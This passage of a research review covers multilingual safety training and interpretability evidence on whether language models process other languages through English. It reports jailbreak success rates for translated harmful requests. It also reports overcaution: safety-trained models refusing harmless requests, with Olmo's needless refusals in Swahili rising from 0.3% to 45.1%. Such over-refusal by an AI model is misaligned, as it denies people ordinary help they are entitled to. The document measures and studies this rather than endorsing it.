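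Some newer models show hardly any gap in safety between English and other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5, with 27 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 0.5% of English requests and 0.4% of translated ones. Olmo 3.1, by contrast, went from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation, while Llama 3.3 was less safe in English than in translation. Such tests don't show whether Qwen's developers taught refusal in many languages or got most of it through transfer.

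### Pulling the languages together

A different approach is to make the model process a request similarly in every language, so that what it learns about answering in one applies to the rest. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, do this by adding an extra term, the multilingual consistency loss, to ordinary safety training. (A loss is a quantity that training pushes down.) It works as follows:

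1. Translate a training request into each of *m* languages.
2. Run every version through the model and take the vector of its last token at one chosen layer.
3. Pass each vector through a small linear map, which trains along with the model, and scale the result to length 1.
4. Put the *m* vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix and calculate its singular values, $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_m$. These describe how the vectors spread over different directions. If all of them lie along one line, every singular value except $s_1$ is zero.
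5. Adjust the model to lower

$$L_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_1/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau} + e^{s_2/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_m/\tau}}$$

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds.

With two languages and τ = 1 the arithmetic is easy to follow. If the English and Swahili vectors are at right angles, both singular values are 1 and the loss is 0.69. At an angle of 60 degrees the values are 1.22 and 0.71, and the loss drops to 0.47. When the vectors point the same way the values are 1.41 and 0, and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.22. (Vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions would score just as well, though translations of the same request are unlikely to start out that far apart.)

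The full training objective is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda L_{\text{cons}}$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is the usual safety loss in one language and λ sets the weight of the new term. Nothing in the consistency term keeps requests with different meanings apart, so that job falls to the usual loss.

The advantage of this method is that nobody has to write or compare answers in Swahili or Pashto. It needs answers in only one language and translations of the requests, which are much easier to get. However, a bad translation would teach the model to match the wrong meaning.

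Bu and colleagues tested it in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish. They report that it brought safety in all of them to about the level of English, reduced the differences between them and had little effect on general ability. Safety also improved in languages outside the training set.

The evaluation measures both average safety and pairwise agreement, the share of language pairs in which the model behaves the same way on the same request. If a model answers a request safely in eight of ten languages, 29 of the 45 pairs agree, or 64%. A model that was unsafe in every language would score 100%, so agreement needs to be read alongside average safety.

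Other researchers aim at a smaller target and train only the neurons that seem to support refusal in every language.

### A separate filter

Developers can also filter the text going into a chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a classifier meant to label text as safe or unsafe in 100 languages. They built it on XLM-R, an older model already trained on text in all 100. The larger version of the classifier has about 0.5 billion parameters.

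They sorted the 100 languages into eight clusters by how XLM-R represents them and took one or two well-resourced languages from each, 13 in all, including English. They then translated an English safety dataset into the other 12 and trained on the result.

Bansal and Mishra tested the classifier on 11 low-resource languages that were not among the 13. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts that the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The larger version averaged 86.3 in English and 84.8 across the 11 languages, ranging from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese. The gap is very small, but most of the 100 languages were not tested.

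The test sets were also machine translations of English ones. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of culturally specific material that was not translated, the larger version scored only 56.8. This fits the low refusal rates on IndoSafety, whose requests were also written with local harms in mind.

A filter's task is easier than a chatbot's because a filter only has to recognise harm, while a chatbot must also decline. CREST therefore shows that recognition can transfer well across languages, but it doesn't change the values of the chatbot behind it.

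### What predicts transfer?

A language's share of the pretraining text is probably the best predictor of how well safety training carries over. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found that several identify it as the main bottleneck. It seems to matter for both the language of the safety training and the language of the test. In Bansal and Mishra's experiments with 15 languages of the Indian subcontinent, a classifier trained only in Hindi averaged 85.6, one trained in Kannada 84.8, and one trained in Sindhi, which has the least text of the three, 78.0. The Hindi classifier even scored slightly higher on Sindhi than one trained in Sindhi (86.1 against 85.6), which is similar to the English and Latvian results from RefusEU.

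*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* reports that a model's internal vectors can also be used to predict how often attacks succeed in a language. Attacks succeed more often the less clearly those vectors separate harmful from harmless requests in that language, compared with English.

Language family has a weaker effect. A classifier trained in Hindi beat one trained in Chinese by 3.6 points on the Indian languages, but the Chinese one led by less than a point on a group of East and Southeast Asian languages. In RefusEU, Czech training carried over well to Polish (3.9% attack success), but Latvian training carried over less well to Lithuanian, its closest relative in the set (18.0%), than to German (11.3%).

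The evidence that script matters is even weaker. Bansal and Mishra suggest that languages in Latin script do better because they share more word fragments with the training languages. But two of the three lowest scores for their smaller classifier were in Icelandic and Hausa, which both use Latin script. They attribute the Icelandic result to the language's complex word forms, which the model breaks into many small pieces, so how a model splits words may matter more than the script.

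### When further training undoes refusals

Fine-tuning an open model to improve its command of an under-served language, such as Hausa or Tibetan, can make it less safe even if the new text is entirely harmless. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) that found this effect with both new and invented languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins et al., 2026) describes the safety effects of harmless multilingual fine-tuning as uneven.

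Safety training can also backfire. In another study that Lemofouet and colleagues review, researchers taught open models to refuse by having them imitate a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreak success rates then rose by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of the refusals the models were trained on were too ambiguous. Filtering out those examples reduced the damage.

### The cost in needless refusals and ability

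RefusEU's main results don't measure needless refusals, because every request in the training set and the main test is meant to be harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a published model trained on RefusEU, and it gave almost no harmful answers in any of MultiJail's ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which RefusEU does not cover. This could mean that the safety training transferred very well or that the model refuses too much. The smaller models Krasnodębska and colleagues trained could still do everyday English tasks such as rephrasing a sentence, so they had not learned to refuse everything, but these tasks are too unlike borderline requests to show whether the models refuse those needlessly.

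Safety training lowered scores on GMMLU, a general knowledge exam, by less than one percentage point. The quality of written answers fell more. The smaller model was rated on a five-point scale for how correctly it carried out everyday tasks. Its average in the low-resource languages fell from 2.1 to 1.1 after English-only training, and to 1.7 after training on all 12 languages.

Neuwinger and colleagues measured needless refusals directly, using harmless counterparts to their harmful requests. The table compares three models before and after their full training, which used example answers and then DPO. All figures are percentages, and the first two columns are averages over non-English languages.

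| Model | Attack success | Needless refusals | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 61.6 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 72.0 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 67.1 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Some of the loss in mathematics may come from the general-purpose examples that Neuwinger and colleagues mixed in, rather than the safety training itself. The rise in needless refusals may also be smaller than it looks, because human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that the "harmless" requests were harmless.

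However, the effect on refusals varied by language. In English, Olmo refused about 10% of the harmless requests that resembled criminal ones, both before and after training. In Swahili, that rate rose from 0.3% to 45.1%, while the model became much less likely to help with a crime.

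## What is the evidence that models route meaning through English?

Refusals learned in English often carry over to other languages, so a model must process those languages partly as it processes English. To find out how, researchers have decoded the vectors in the middle layers while a model works on French, Chinese or Swahili text, and have repeatedly found English words, even when neither the prompt nor the answer contains any English.

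### The logit lens

Much of this evidence comes from the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's vector as if it were the last layer's. A pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist described it on the forum LessWrong in 2020. The lens multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

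$$p_j = \text{softmax}(W_U\, v_j), \qquad \text{where} \quad \text{softmax}(z)_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the vector after layer *j* (usually rescaled first), $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $p_j$ is the list of probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

The logit lens needs no extra training, but it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a refinement called the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies $v_j$ by a matrix that estimates how changes at layer *j* affect the model's later output, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives readable words in some earlier layers where the logit lens gives gibberish. Most studies of multilingual models still use the logit lens.

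### From "fleur" to "flower"

The best-known study, by Wendler and colleagues, examined Llama 2, a model from 2023. Its exact numbers are now dated, but later studies build on its design.

One prompt in the study lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and leaves the Chinese blank. The last layer of the smallest Llama 2 correctly predicts 花 (flower), but in the middle layers the logit lens gives the English word "flower".

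To see whether this was typical, Wendler and colleagues tested all three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) on translating a word, repeating a word, and filling in the missing word in a sentence (a cloze task). They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probability of each word and its translation directly from the lens. They also ran the tasks in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English translation.

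In the largest model, translation into Chinese went through three phases.

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

An uncertainty of 14 bits is like guessing among about 16,000 equally likely tokens, while 1–2 bits is like guessing among two to four. The lens therefore shows almost nothing for the first half of the layers. Then the English word appears quite suddenly, and the Chinese word overtakes it only near the end. The smaller models followed the same pattern in both the translation and cloze tasks.

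English usually came first in the repetition task too, although the model only had to copy a word. Chinese was the exception, as the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suggest that this is due to how the model splits words into tokens. All of the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The detour through English seems to be smaller when more of a language's words have their own tokens.

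### Why this might not be translation

Wendler and colleagues think it is too simple to say that Llama 2 translates the prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back. They measured each vector's token energy, which is how much of the vector lies along the directions that the output tokens occupy. It stayed at around 20% through the layers where English tokens were more probable than Chinese ones, and rose to 30% only when Chinese tokens became more probable. If a middle layer held just the word "flower", its token energy would presumably be higher. Most of the vector must hold something else that the logit lens can't detect, such as the context or which language to answer in.

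They propose instead that the middle layers work in a concept space, where a vector stands for a meaning that any language could express. In their account, English words rank highest because the model was trained on so much English that the vectors for English words lie closer to the concepts than those for words in other languages.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that vectors have three coordinates, one for the concept of a flower, one for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and one for everything else. Let the output vector for "flower" be (0.9, −0.4, 0) and the one for 花 be (0.6, 0.8, 0). A middle-layer vector of (3, 0, 4) has no language component, but "flower" scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and 花 scores 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If these were the only two words, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 71%. The 4 in the last coordinate doesn't affect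 either score. If later layers turn the vector to (3, 4, 0), 花 scores much higher than "flower", at 5.0 to 1.1.

The lens can therefore show an English word even if the model never represents the word itself. On this account, English still has an advantage because its words match the concepts most closely.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wendler and colleagues used single words in artificial prompts. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to ordinary text, and also to arithmetic, program code, images and sound. They borrowed the name from a theory in neuroscience, according to which one region of the brain combines information from vision, hearing and the other senses. Their hypothesis has two parts:

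1. Inputs with the same meaning have similar vectors in the middle layers, whatever form they come in.
2. Those vectors lie close to words in the language that dominated the model's training.

To test the first part, they took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and compared the vectors that four models produced for each pair. Similarity between vectors is hard to interpret on its own, so they subtracted the average similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other. The vectors of translations were more alike than those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. This was true even of BLOOM, a model with no dominant training language.

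For the second part, they gave Llama 3 a thousand passages of Chinese from Wikipedia, each cut off partway. They used the logit lens to compare how likely the next Chinese token and its English translation were at each layer. In the early layers, neither token was more likely than chance. The English token was more likely than the Chinese one from layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, and the Chinese token was more likely after that.

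Results from Llama 3 alone can't show whether English is special or whether any dominant language would have the same effect. So Wu and colleagues also tested Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese. When it processed English text, its representations were closer to Chinese in the middle layers and closer to English only in the last layers. BLOOM's middle layers were not clearly closest to any language, and the nearest tokens were mostly meaningless symbols. These results are good evidence that the lean towards English comes from the training data.

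Wu and colleagues tested whether the shared space affects what the model writes or is only a by-product of training. They subtracted the vector for "Bad" from the vector for "Good" and added the result to a middle layer while Llama 3 continued Spanish or Chinese text. To make the text more negative, they reversed the subtraction. The English words shifted the sentiment about as well as the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words did, usually with little loss of fluency.

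The researchers did something similar with sums. Given "4=1+", the model would normally write 3. When they added a vector made from English phrases about numbers, it wrote 2 and then "+1", adjusting the rest of the sum to fit rather than only swapping one digit for another. At the best setting, this worked for more than 90% of the 846 sums.

### Which words pass through English?

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) looked at longer stretches of writing. They had four open models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in the logit lens.

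In one example, Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. The lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English for small grammatical words such as *du* and *le*. Nouns and verbs often passed through English in all four models, but prepositions and articles rarely did, at least in Llama and Aya 23. The English sometimes appeared several tokens early, as "growing" did before the model wrote *kweken* in a Dutch sentence about people growing their own food.

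For Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. Mandarin gives the cleanest comparison because it shares no spellings with English, whereas a Dutch word like *water* could be either language. Aya, which had the lowest share, was trained on 23 languages. But training languages don't fully explain the differences, because Mixtral and Llama differ even in French and German, which both models saw plenty of in training. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) found that how English a model looks also depends partly on the probe.

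Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards 72 target words, such as "animal", by adding a vector for the topic and another for the output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. Topic vectors made from English sentences worked best, even better than those made from sentences in the output language. They conclude that the models choose content words in a space centred on English rather than a universal one, in which vectors from every language should work about equally well.

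This goes further than the results of Wu and colleagues, who found English and the text's own language about equally effective. But the tests differed. Shifting a text's mood is easier than getting a particular word into it, and Wu and colleagues tried only two languages besides English.

Another of Schut and colleagues' experiments supports a shared space. They took a model's vectors for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch and mixed them in various proportions. If each vector is roughly the sum of a fact and a language,

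$$v_{\text{English}} \approx v_{\text{Ottawa}} + v_{\text{in English}}, \qquad v_{\text{Dutch}} \approx v_{\text{Ottawa}} + v_{\text{in Dutch}}$$

then any mixture keeps the whole of the fact and blends only the languages. Across many such facts, mixing hardly affected accuracy, but it did change which language the model answered in. The models tended to prefer English, so even here the two languages were not on an equal footing.

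### Shared circuits in Claude

The logit lens can only show what a vector resembles. Anthropic's researchers have used a different method on the company's own models. They break a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or an idea. They then trace how these features influence each other and the final answer.

Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and opposites became active in all three languages. Together they activated features for largeness, and language-specific features then produced the right word.

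The researchers tested this account by changing one part at a time. They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they had found using an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for smallness with ones for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", also in the right language. They could also change only the language of the answer. These tests are stronger evidence than similarity between vectors because they show that the shared features affect the answer. However, the swap to synonyms required setting the new features to about four to six times their normal strength, so the account may be missing part of the mechanism.

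Three versions of one short question are also too small a sample to show how common shared features are, so the researchers compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If 300 features are active in the English text, 300 in the French and 150 in both, the overlap is 150 out of 450, or 33%. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and the proportion of features shared across languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

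English still had some advantage in Claude. The features for largeness promoted "large" more directly than they promoted the French or Chinese word, which depended more on extra features for the output language. The researchers conclude that the representation is genuinely multilingual but defaults to English output. Wendler and colleagues reached a similar interpretation from a different kind of evidence.

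The overlap between languages also seems to grow as a text goes on. In preliminary work, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs usually shared more features than the first sentences did. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences usually shared fewer, so position alone doesn't explain the increase. Jermyn and Gurnee think the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. If so, tests on single words could underestimate the overlap between languages.

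### Does the shared space need English?

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own small models on different mixes of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese to see what changed. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this experiment on Claude. The share of English ranged from 90% down to 20%, and one further model was trained without English. The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model, which is a second network that reproduces part of each layer's calculation using features. Anthropic used the same kind of tool to trace Claude.

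They scored how multilingual each feature is by how evenly its activity is spread over the five languages:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

where $p_l$ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language *l*. A feature that responds to only one language scores 0. One that responds equally to two scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, average scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. This pattern was much the same whatever the share of English. It also appeared in the model trained without English, where scores peaked at layers 5 and 6, so a shared space can form without English or any other dominant language.

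As the amount of English in the training data increased, the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84%. English also needed fewer dedicated features in the last layers, which again suggests that it acts as the default output language.

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, with at most 178 million parameters. The pattern also appeared in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 but not in the 4-layer models, so depth seems to matter. The results don't show how strongly a frontier model leans towards English.

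A developer's choices after pretraining may also matter. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens on models answering difficult science questions in English. Qwen 3 shifted to English in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Swallow shifted in the last few layers, while most of the tokens in CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese, were Japanese from the early layers on. Qwen 3 and Swallow also showed many Chinese tokens, so the middle layers of a newer model are not always English.

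### Reasoning before it is written down

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they may have found the answer before they finish writing. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in 11 languages, using versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

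The researchers had each model reason through 250 school mathematics problems in the language of the question. They then cut the reasoning short at various points and asked for the answer immediately. In English, French and Chinese, the largest model was right about a fifth of the time with no written reasoning at all. Their latent reasoning score summarises the results:

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

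Here *a*(*r*) is the share of problems the model gets right after a fraction *r* of its reasoning, and *g*(*r*) is the share of those problems in which the answer has already appeared in the text. A high score means the model often has the right answer before writing it down. The largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German and 0.46 in Thai, but 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu.

Some of the correct answers came from memory. When the researchers changed a number in problems that a model had solved without written reasoning, it still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. On harder competition problems, scores fell almost to zero in every language.

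Liu and colleagues used the logit lens to track how the correct answer rose in the ranking of possible tokens from layer to layer. The curves were very similar in all 11 languages. This suggests a common process, but it doesn't show whether that process uses English, because the answers are numbers and look the same in every language.

The evidence for English comes from comparing each language's vectors with those for the same problem in English. The vectors for high-resource languages were the most similar, including those for Chinese and Russian, which use different scripts from English. German stayed close to English whether or not the model solved the problem, while Thai was closer when the model succeeded. Swahili was further away in both cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relatedness between languages might explain part of this.

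Refusal rates also fall from high-resource to low-resource languages. The two patterns might be linked, since a request that the model represents far from its English equivalent might be less likely to trigger a refusal learned in English. This is still a guess, because Liu and colleagues tested only mathematics.

### English first, then the content

In the most recent study, *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) examined when each kind of information becomes available. They looked for passages that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the vector of the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, to see what changed. As a control, they copied a vector from a good translation of an unrelated passage.

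In Gemma 3, copying a vector from a translation into English had little effect before layer 15. By layer 16 it made the model switch to English, but a vector from an unrelated passage worked just as well, so the vector was conveying the language and not yet the meaning. The meaning transferred one layer later. The clearest evidence came from a reading test with four possible answers, using questions the model had answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Copying the vector from the correctly answered version gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. An unrelated vector never did better than about chance (25%).

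The order was the same in two other models. The table gives the layer at which each effect begins.

| | Gemma 3 (4B) | Qwen 3.5 (9B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content carries over | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Switch between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The early switch to English is partly expected, because the copied vector came from a run in which the model had been told to write English. The later switch to most other languages is more informative. In Gemma, vectors from translations into languages such as Chinese or Hindi mostly took effect only at layers 22 to 24, and they worked less often than the English ones. At best, 44% of answers switched from Khmer to Chinese and 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish, compared with 68% to 94% for a switch to English.

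In Llama, the change built up over several layers, so the stages were harder to separate. All three models were pretrained but not safety-trained, so the experiment can't show where in this sequence a refusal would arise.

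## Is the internal signal English, a shared concept space, or an effect of the measurement?

Researchers agree that English words turn up when they decode the middle layers of many models, but they disagree about why. The model may use English as a pivot, translating a request into English, working on it there and translating the result back. Wendler and colleagues favour another explanation, that the model works in a language-neutral space of concepts that lie closest to English words. The English may also be mostly an artefact of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix, made for the last layer, to vectors from the middle layers.

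| Reading | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| English pivot | Every sound method detects English in the middle layers. Vectors from English prompts work better than others when copied into a new run, and half-finished sentences have English word order. |
| Neutral space | One concept vector serves every language, and a blend of vectors from several languages works at least as well as an English one. |
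| Artefact | Different methods find different languages in the same vector, and the English fades when the method changes. |

The closeness of high-resource languages to English during reasoning has more than one possible explanation. Liu and colleagues take it as a sign of a pathway centred on English, but languages that meet in a neutral space would also end up close to English and to each other.

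### Three probes on the same vectors

To test whether the internal signal is an effect of the measurement, Bayazit and colleagues applied the logit lens and two other probes to the same vectors, in up to 12 models and 27 languages.

The tuned lens works like the logit lens but corrects each vector first:

$$p_j = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U (A_j v_j + b_j)\bigr)$$

Researchers train a separate matrix $A_j$ and vector $b_j$ for each layer so that the corrected vector resembles the one the last layer will produce. This correction addresses the objection that the middle layers may use different coordinates from the last one.

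The geometric probe produces no words. Bayazit and colleagues ran up to 100 prompts in each language through a model and, at every layer, fitted a bell-shaped cloud to the vectors from each language. They then calculated how likely a new vector is to belong to each cloud:

$$q(\ell) = \frac{N(v_j;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k N(v_j;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is the centre of the cloud for language ℓ, $\Sigma_\ell$ is its spread, and *N* is the density of the cloud at $v_j$.

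An invented case shows how the probes can disagree. The logit lens read the earlier middle-layer vector (3, 0, 4) as "flower", whatever its last coordinate. If vectors from Chinese prompts clustered tightly around (3, 0, 4) and those from English prompts around (3, 0, −4), the geometric probe would class the same vector as Chinese with near certainty. Both results would be correct, because the lens measures which word the vector is closest to producing, while the geometric probe measures which language's prompts usually produce vectors like it.

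Real models behaved much like this. On exam questions in ten non-English languages, the logit lens found far more English than the geometric probe did, especially in the third quarter of the layers. In Llama 3.1, the logit lens still showed a strong English signal at layers where the geometric probe already favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens also favoured the language of the question, but this is weak evidence against English. Researchers train the tuned lens to imitate the last layer, so it may show the output language too early and hide whatever came before it.

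The English signal also depends on the model. Bayazit and colleagues had three models translate words between languages other than English, and added up the probability of every token that could begin the right word in each language. Llama 2 often gave the English word substantial probability. Aya-23 gave it less and Apertus less still, and in Apertus the target language became dominant earlier. The models with weaker English signals scored higher on INCLUDE, an exam in 44 languages, where Llama 2 got 27.7% right, Aya-23 40.1% and Apertus 53.1%.

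The English signal is partly an effect of the measurement, since the choice of probe changes how much English researchers find. But measurement can't be the whole explanation, because the geometric probe also found English in Aya-23, where many vectors moved into the English cloud for a few layers and then out again. In Apertus, the vectors that left the prompt's language nearly always moved to a language other than English.

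Bayazit and colleagues found that the chat versions of their models looked hardly more English inside than the versions before chat training. They had expected a larger difference because chat training is mostly in English. If the result holds generally, mostly English safety training can work without making the middle layers more English.

Nobody knows the true internal language, if any, of these vectors, so the comparison can't show which probe is right. It also left out very low-resource languages, where models most often fail to refuse harmful requests.

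### When the geometry misleads

The geometric probe has its own weakness, because the vectors in a language model tend to crowd into a narrow cone rather than spread out in all directions. This crowding, called anisotropy, makes unrelated vectors look alike. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. After their average, (10, 0), is subtracted, they point in opposite directions.

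In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) used 21 models to test four measures of how far languages share representations. One measure fits a cloud to each language, much as Bayazit and colleagues do, and counts how many tokens fit another language's cloud better than their own. Both teams first compress the vectors to the fewest directions that account for 98% of the variation.

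In Qwen 3, SmolLM3 and most versions of BLOOM, the compression kept only two of each vector's thousand or more directions at the layers where this measure showed the most sharing. Holmström and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell ten languages apart. It did no better than chance with only those two directions, but was right 96–99% of the time with all the others. The languages looked mixed because the compression had discarded the information that separates them.

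The table compares four of the models. The neighbour measure uses no compression and reflects how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. Transfer is the model's average accuracy in other languages after training on five tasks in English.

| Model | Directions kept | Sharing by clouds | Sharing by neighbours | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B (mostly English) | 3,477 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
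| XGLM 4.5B | 1,702 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The cloud measure gives similar scores to XGLM, a multilingual model, and OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English. The neighbour measure ranks the models more sensibly and also predicts transfer best, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across all 21 models, compared with 0.52 for the cloud measure. But all ten test languages are fairly well resourced, so nobody knows whether the neighbour measure works for low-resource languages such as Khmer or Yoruba.

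Bayazit and colleagues tested none of these models, so it is unclear how much the problem affects their results. It could explain some of the early mixing of languages that their geometric probe found, but probably not why the probe tends to find less English than the logit lens does.

Tools that break vectors into features can also be skewed. Harrasse and colleagues point out that researchers need to train them on balanced amounts of each language, or the features will favour the dominant one. Even when features are similar across languages, the model may not use them in the same way. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that finds more similar features across languages, but when the researchers swapped those features between languages during mathematics problems, greater similarity did not consistently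 make them more interchangeable.

### Changing the language but not the concept

To find out what a model does with a vector, researchers copy it from one run (the source) into another (the target) and let the second run finish, which they call activation patching:

$$v_{j,i}(\text{target}) \leftarrow v_{j,k}(\text{source})$$

where *j* is the layer and *i* and *k* are the positions of the two tokens. If the output changes, the copied vector held something that later layers use.

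Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied this to the smallest Llama 2. In one example, the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the vector of the source prompt's last token into the target prompt, one layer at a time, using 200 pairs of prompts.

| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely answer |
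|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) |

Copying the last token's vector in layers 12 to 16 changes the language of the answer but not the concept. Dumas and colleagues could also change the concept while keeping the language. When they instead copied the vector of the word to be translated, the model wrote "book" in Chinese.

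This suggests that the model stores the concept and the language separately, but it might instead store "lemon in French" as a single item and have a separate procedure for each pair of languages. Averaging can distinguish these explanations. If a vector is roughly the sum of a concept and a language, the average of the vectors for "book" from several language pairs still contains the whole concept. If concept and language are entangled, the model should be unable to use the average.

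When Dumas and colleagues inserted such averages, Llama 2 translated the concepts better than it normally did. It could also write a definition of a concept from the averaged vector alone. The findings held in six other models, including the largest Llama 2, Llama 3, Aya-23 and Gemma 2.

They suggest that such shared concepts would explain why safety training in English carries over to other languages. That is plausible, but their experiments involve single nouns, and whether a request is harmful depends on much more than the meaning of one word.

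### How the shared space forms

The average's success rules out wholly separate representations for each language, but not translation through English. If Llama 2 turned every word into English first, the average would be a blend of English vectors and would work just as well.

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) studied EuroLLM, a small model trained mainly on European languages, at 26 points during its training. At each point they tried to make it write a different noun by inserting either a vector averaged over many language pairs without English or a vector from a prompt that only copied an English word. When the answer had to be in English, the English vector worked better at first, though the average was not far behind. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, the average did as well or better.

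A model that pivots through English should do best with English vectors, so the better result with the averaged vector favours a language-neutral space. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the average draws on dozens of language pairs, which smooths out noise, while the English vector comes from only one.

The shared space formed early in EuroLLM's training. Even then, inserting an average usually worked about as well as asking the model to translate the word normally. Körner and colleagues found no sign that the model first built a separate set of concepts for each language and merged them later.

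Some languages are better connected to that space than others. Inserted averages helped most when the answer was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, the same order as their shares of the training text. Results were erratic for prompts in Swahili, which EuroLLM was not trained on. A model might therefore be able to use the shared concepts in a low-resource language, but not reliably.

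Körner and colleagues also checked the answers by hand and found that some of the apparent improvement was not better translation. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". EuroLLM sometimes chose "avocado", but switched to "lawyer" when given an average over languages that have different words for the two. It also tended to copy the French *tour* unchanged, because "tour" is also an English word, but with the average it wrote "tower". The average had indicated which meaning the researchers wanted, and this probably accounts for some of the gain in Llama 2 as well.

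### What the English default consists of

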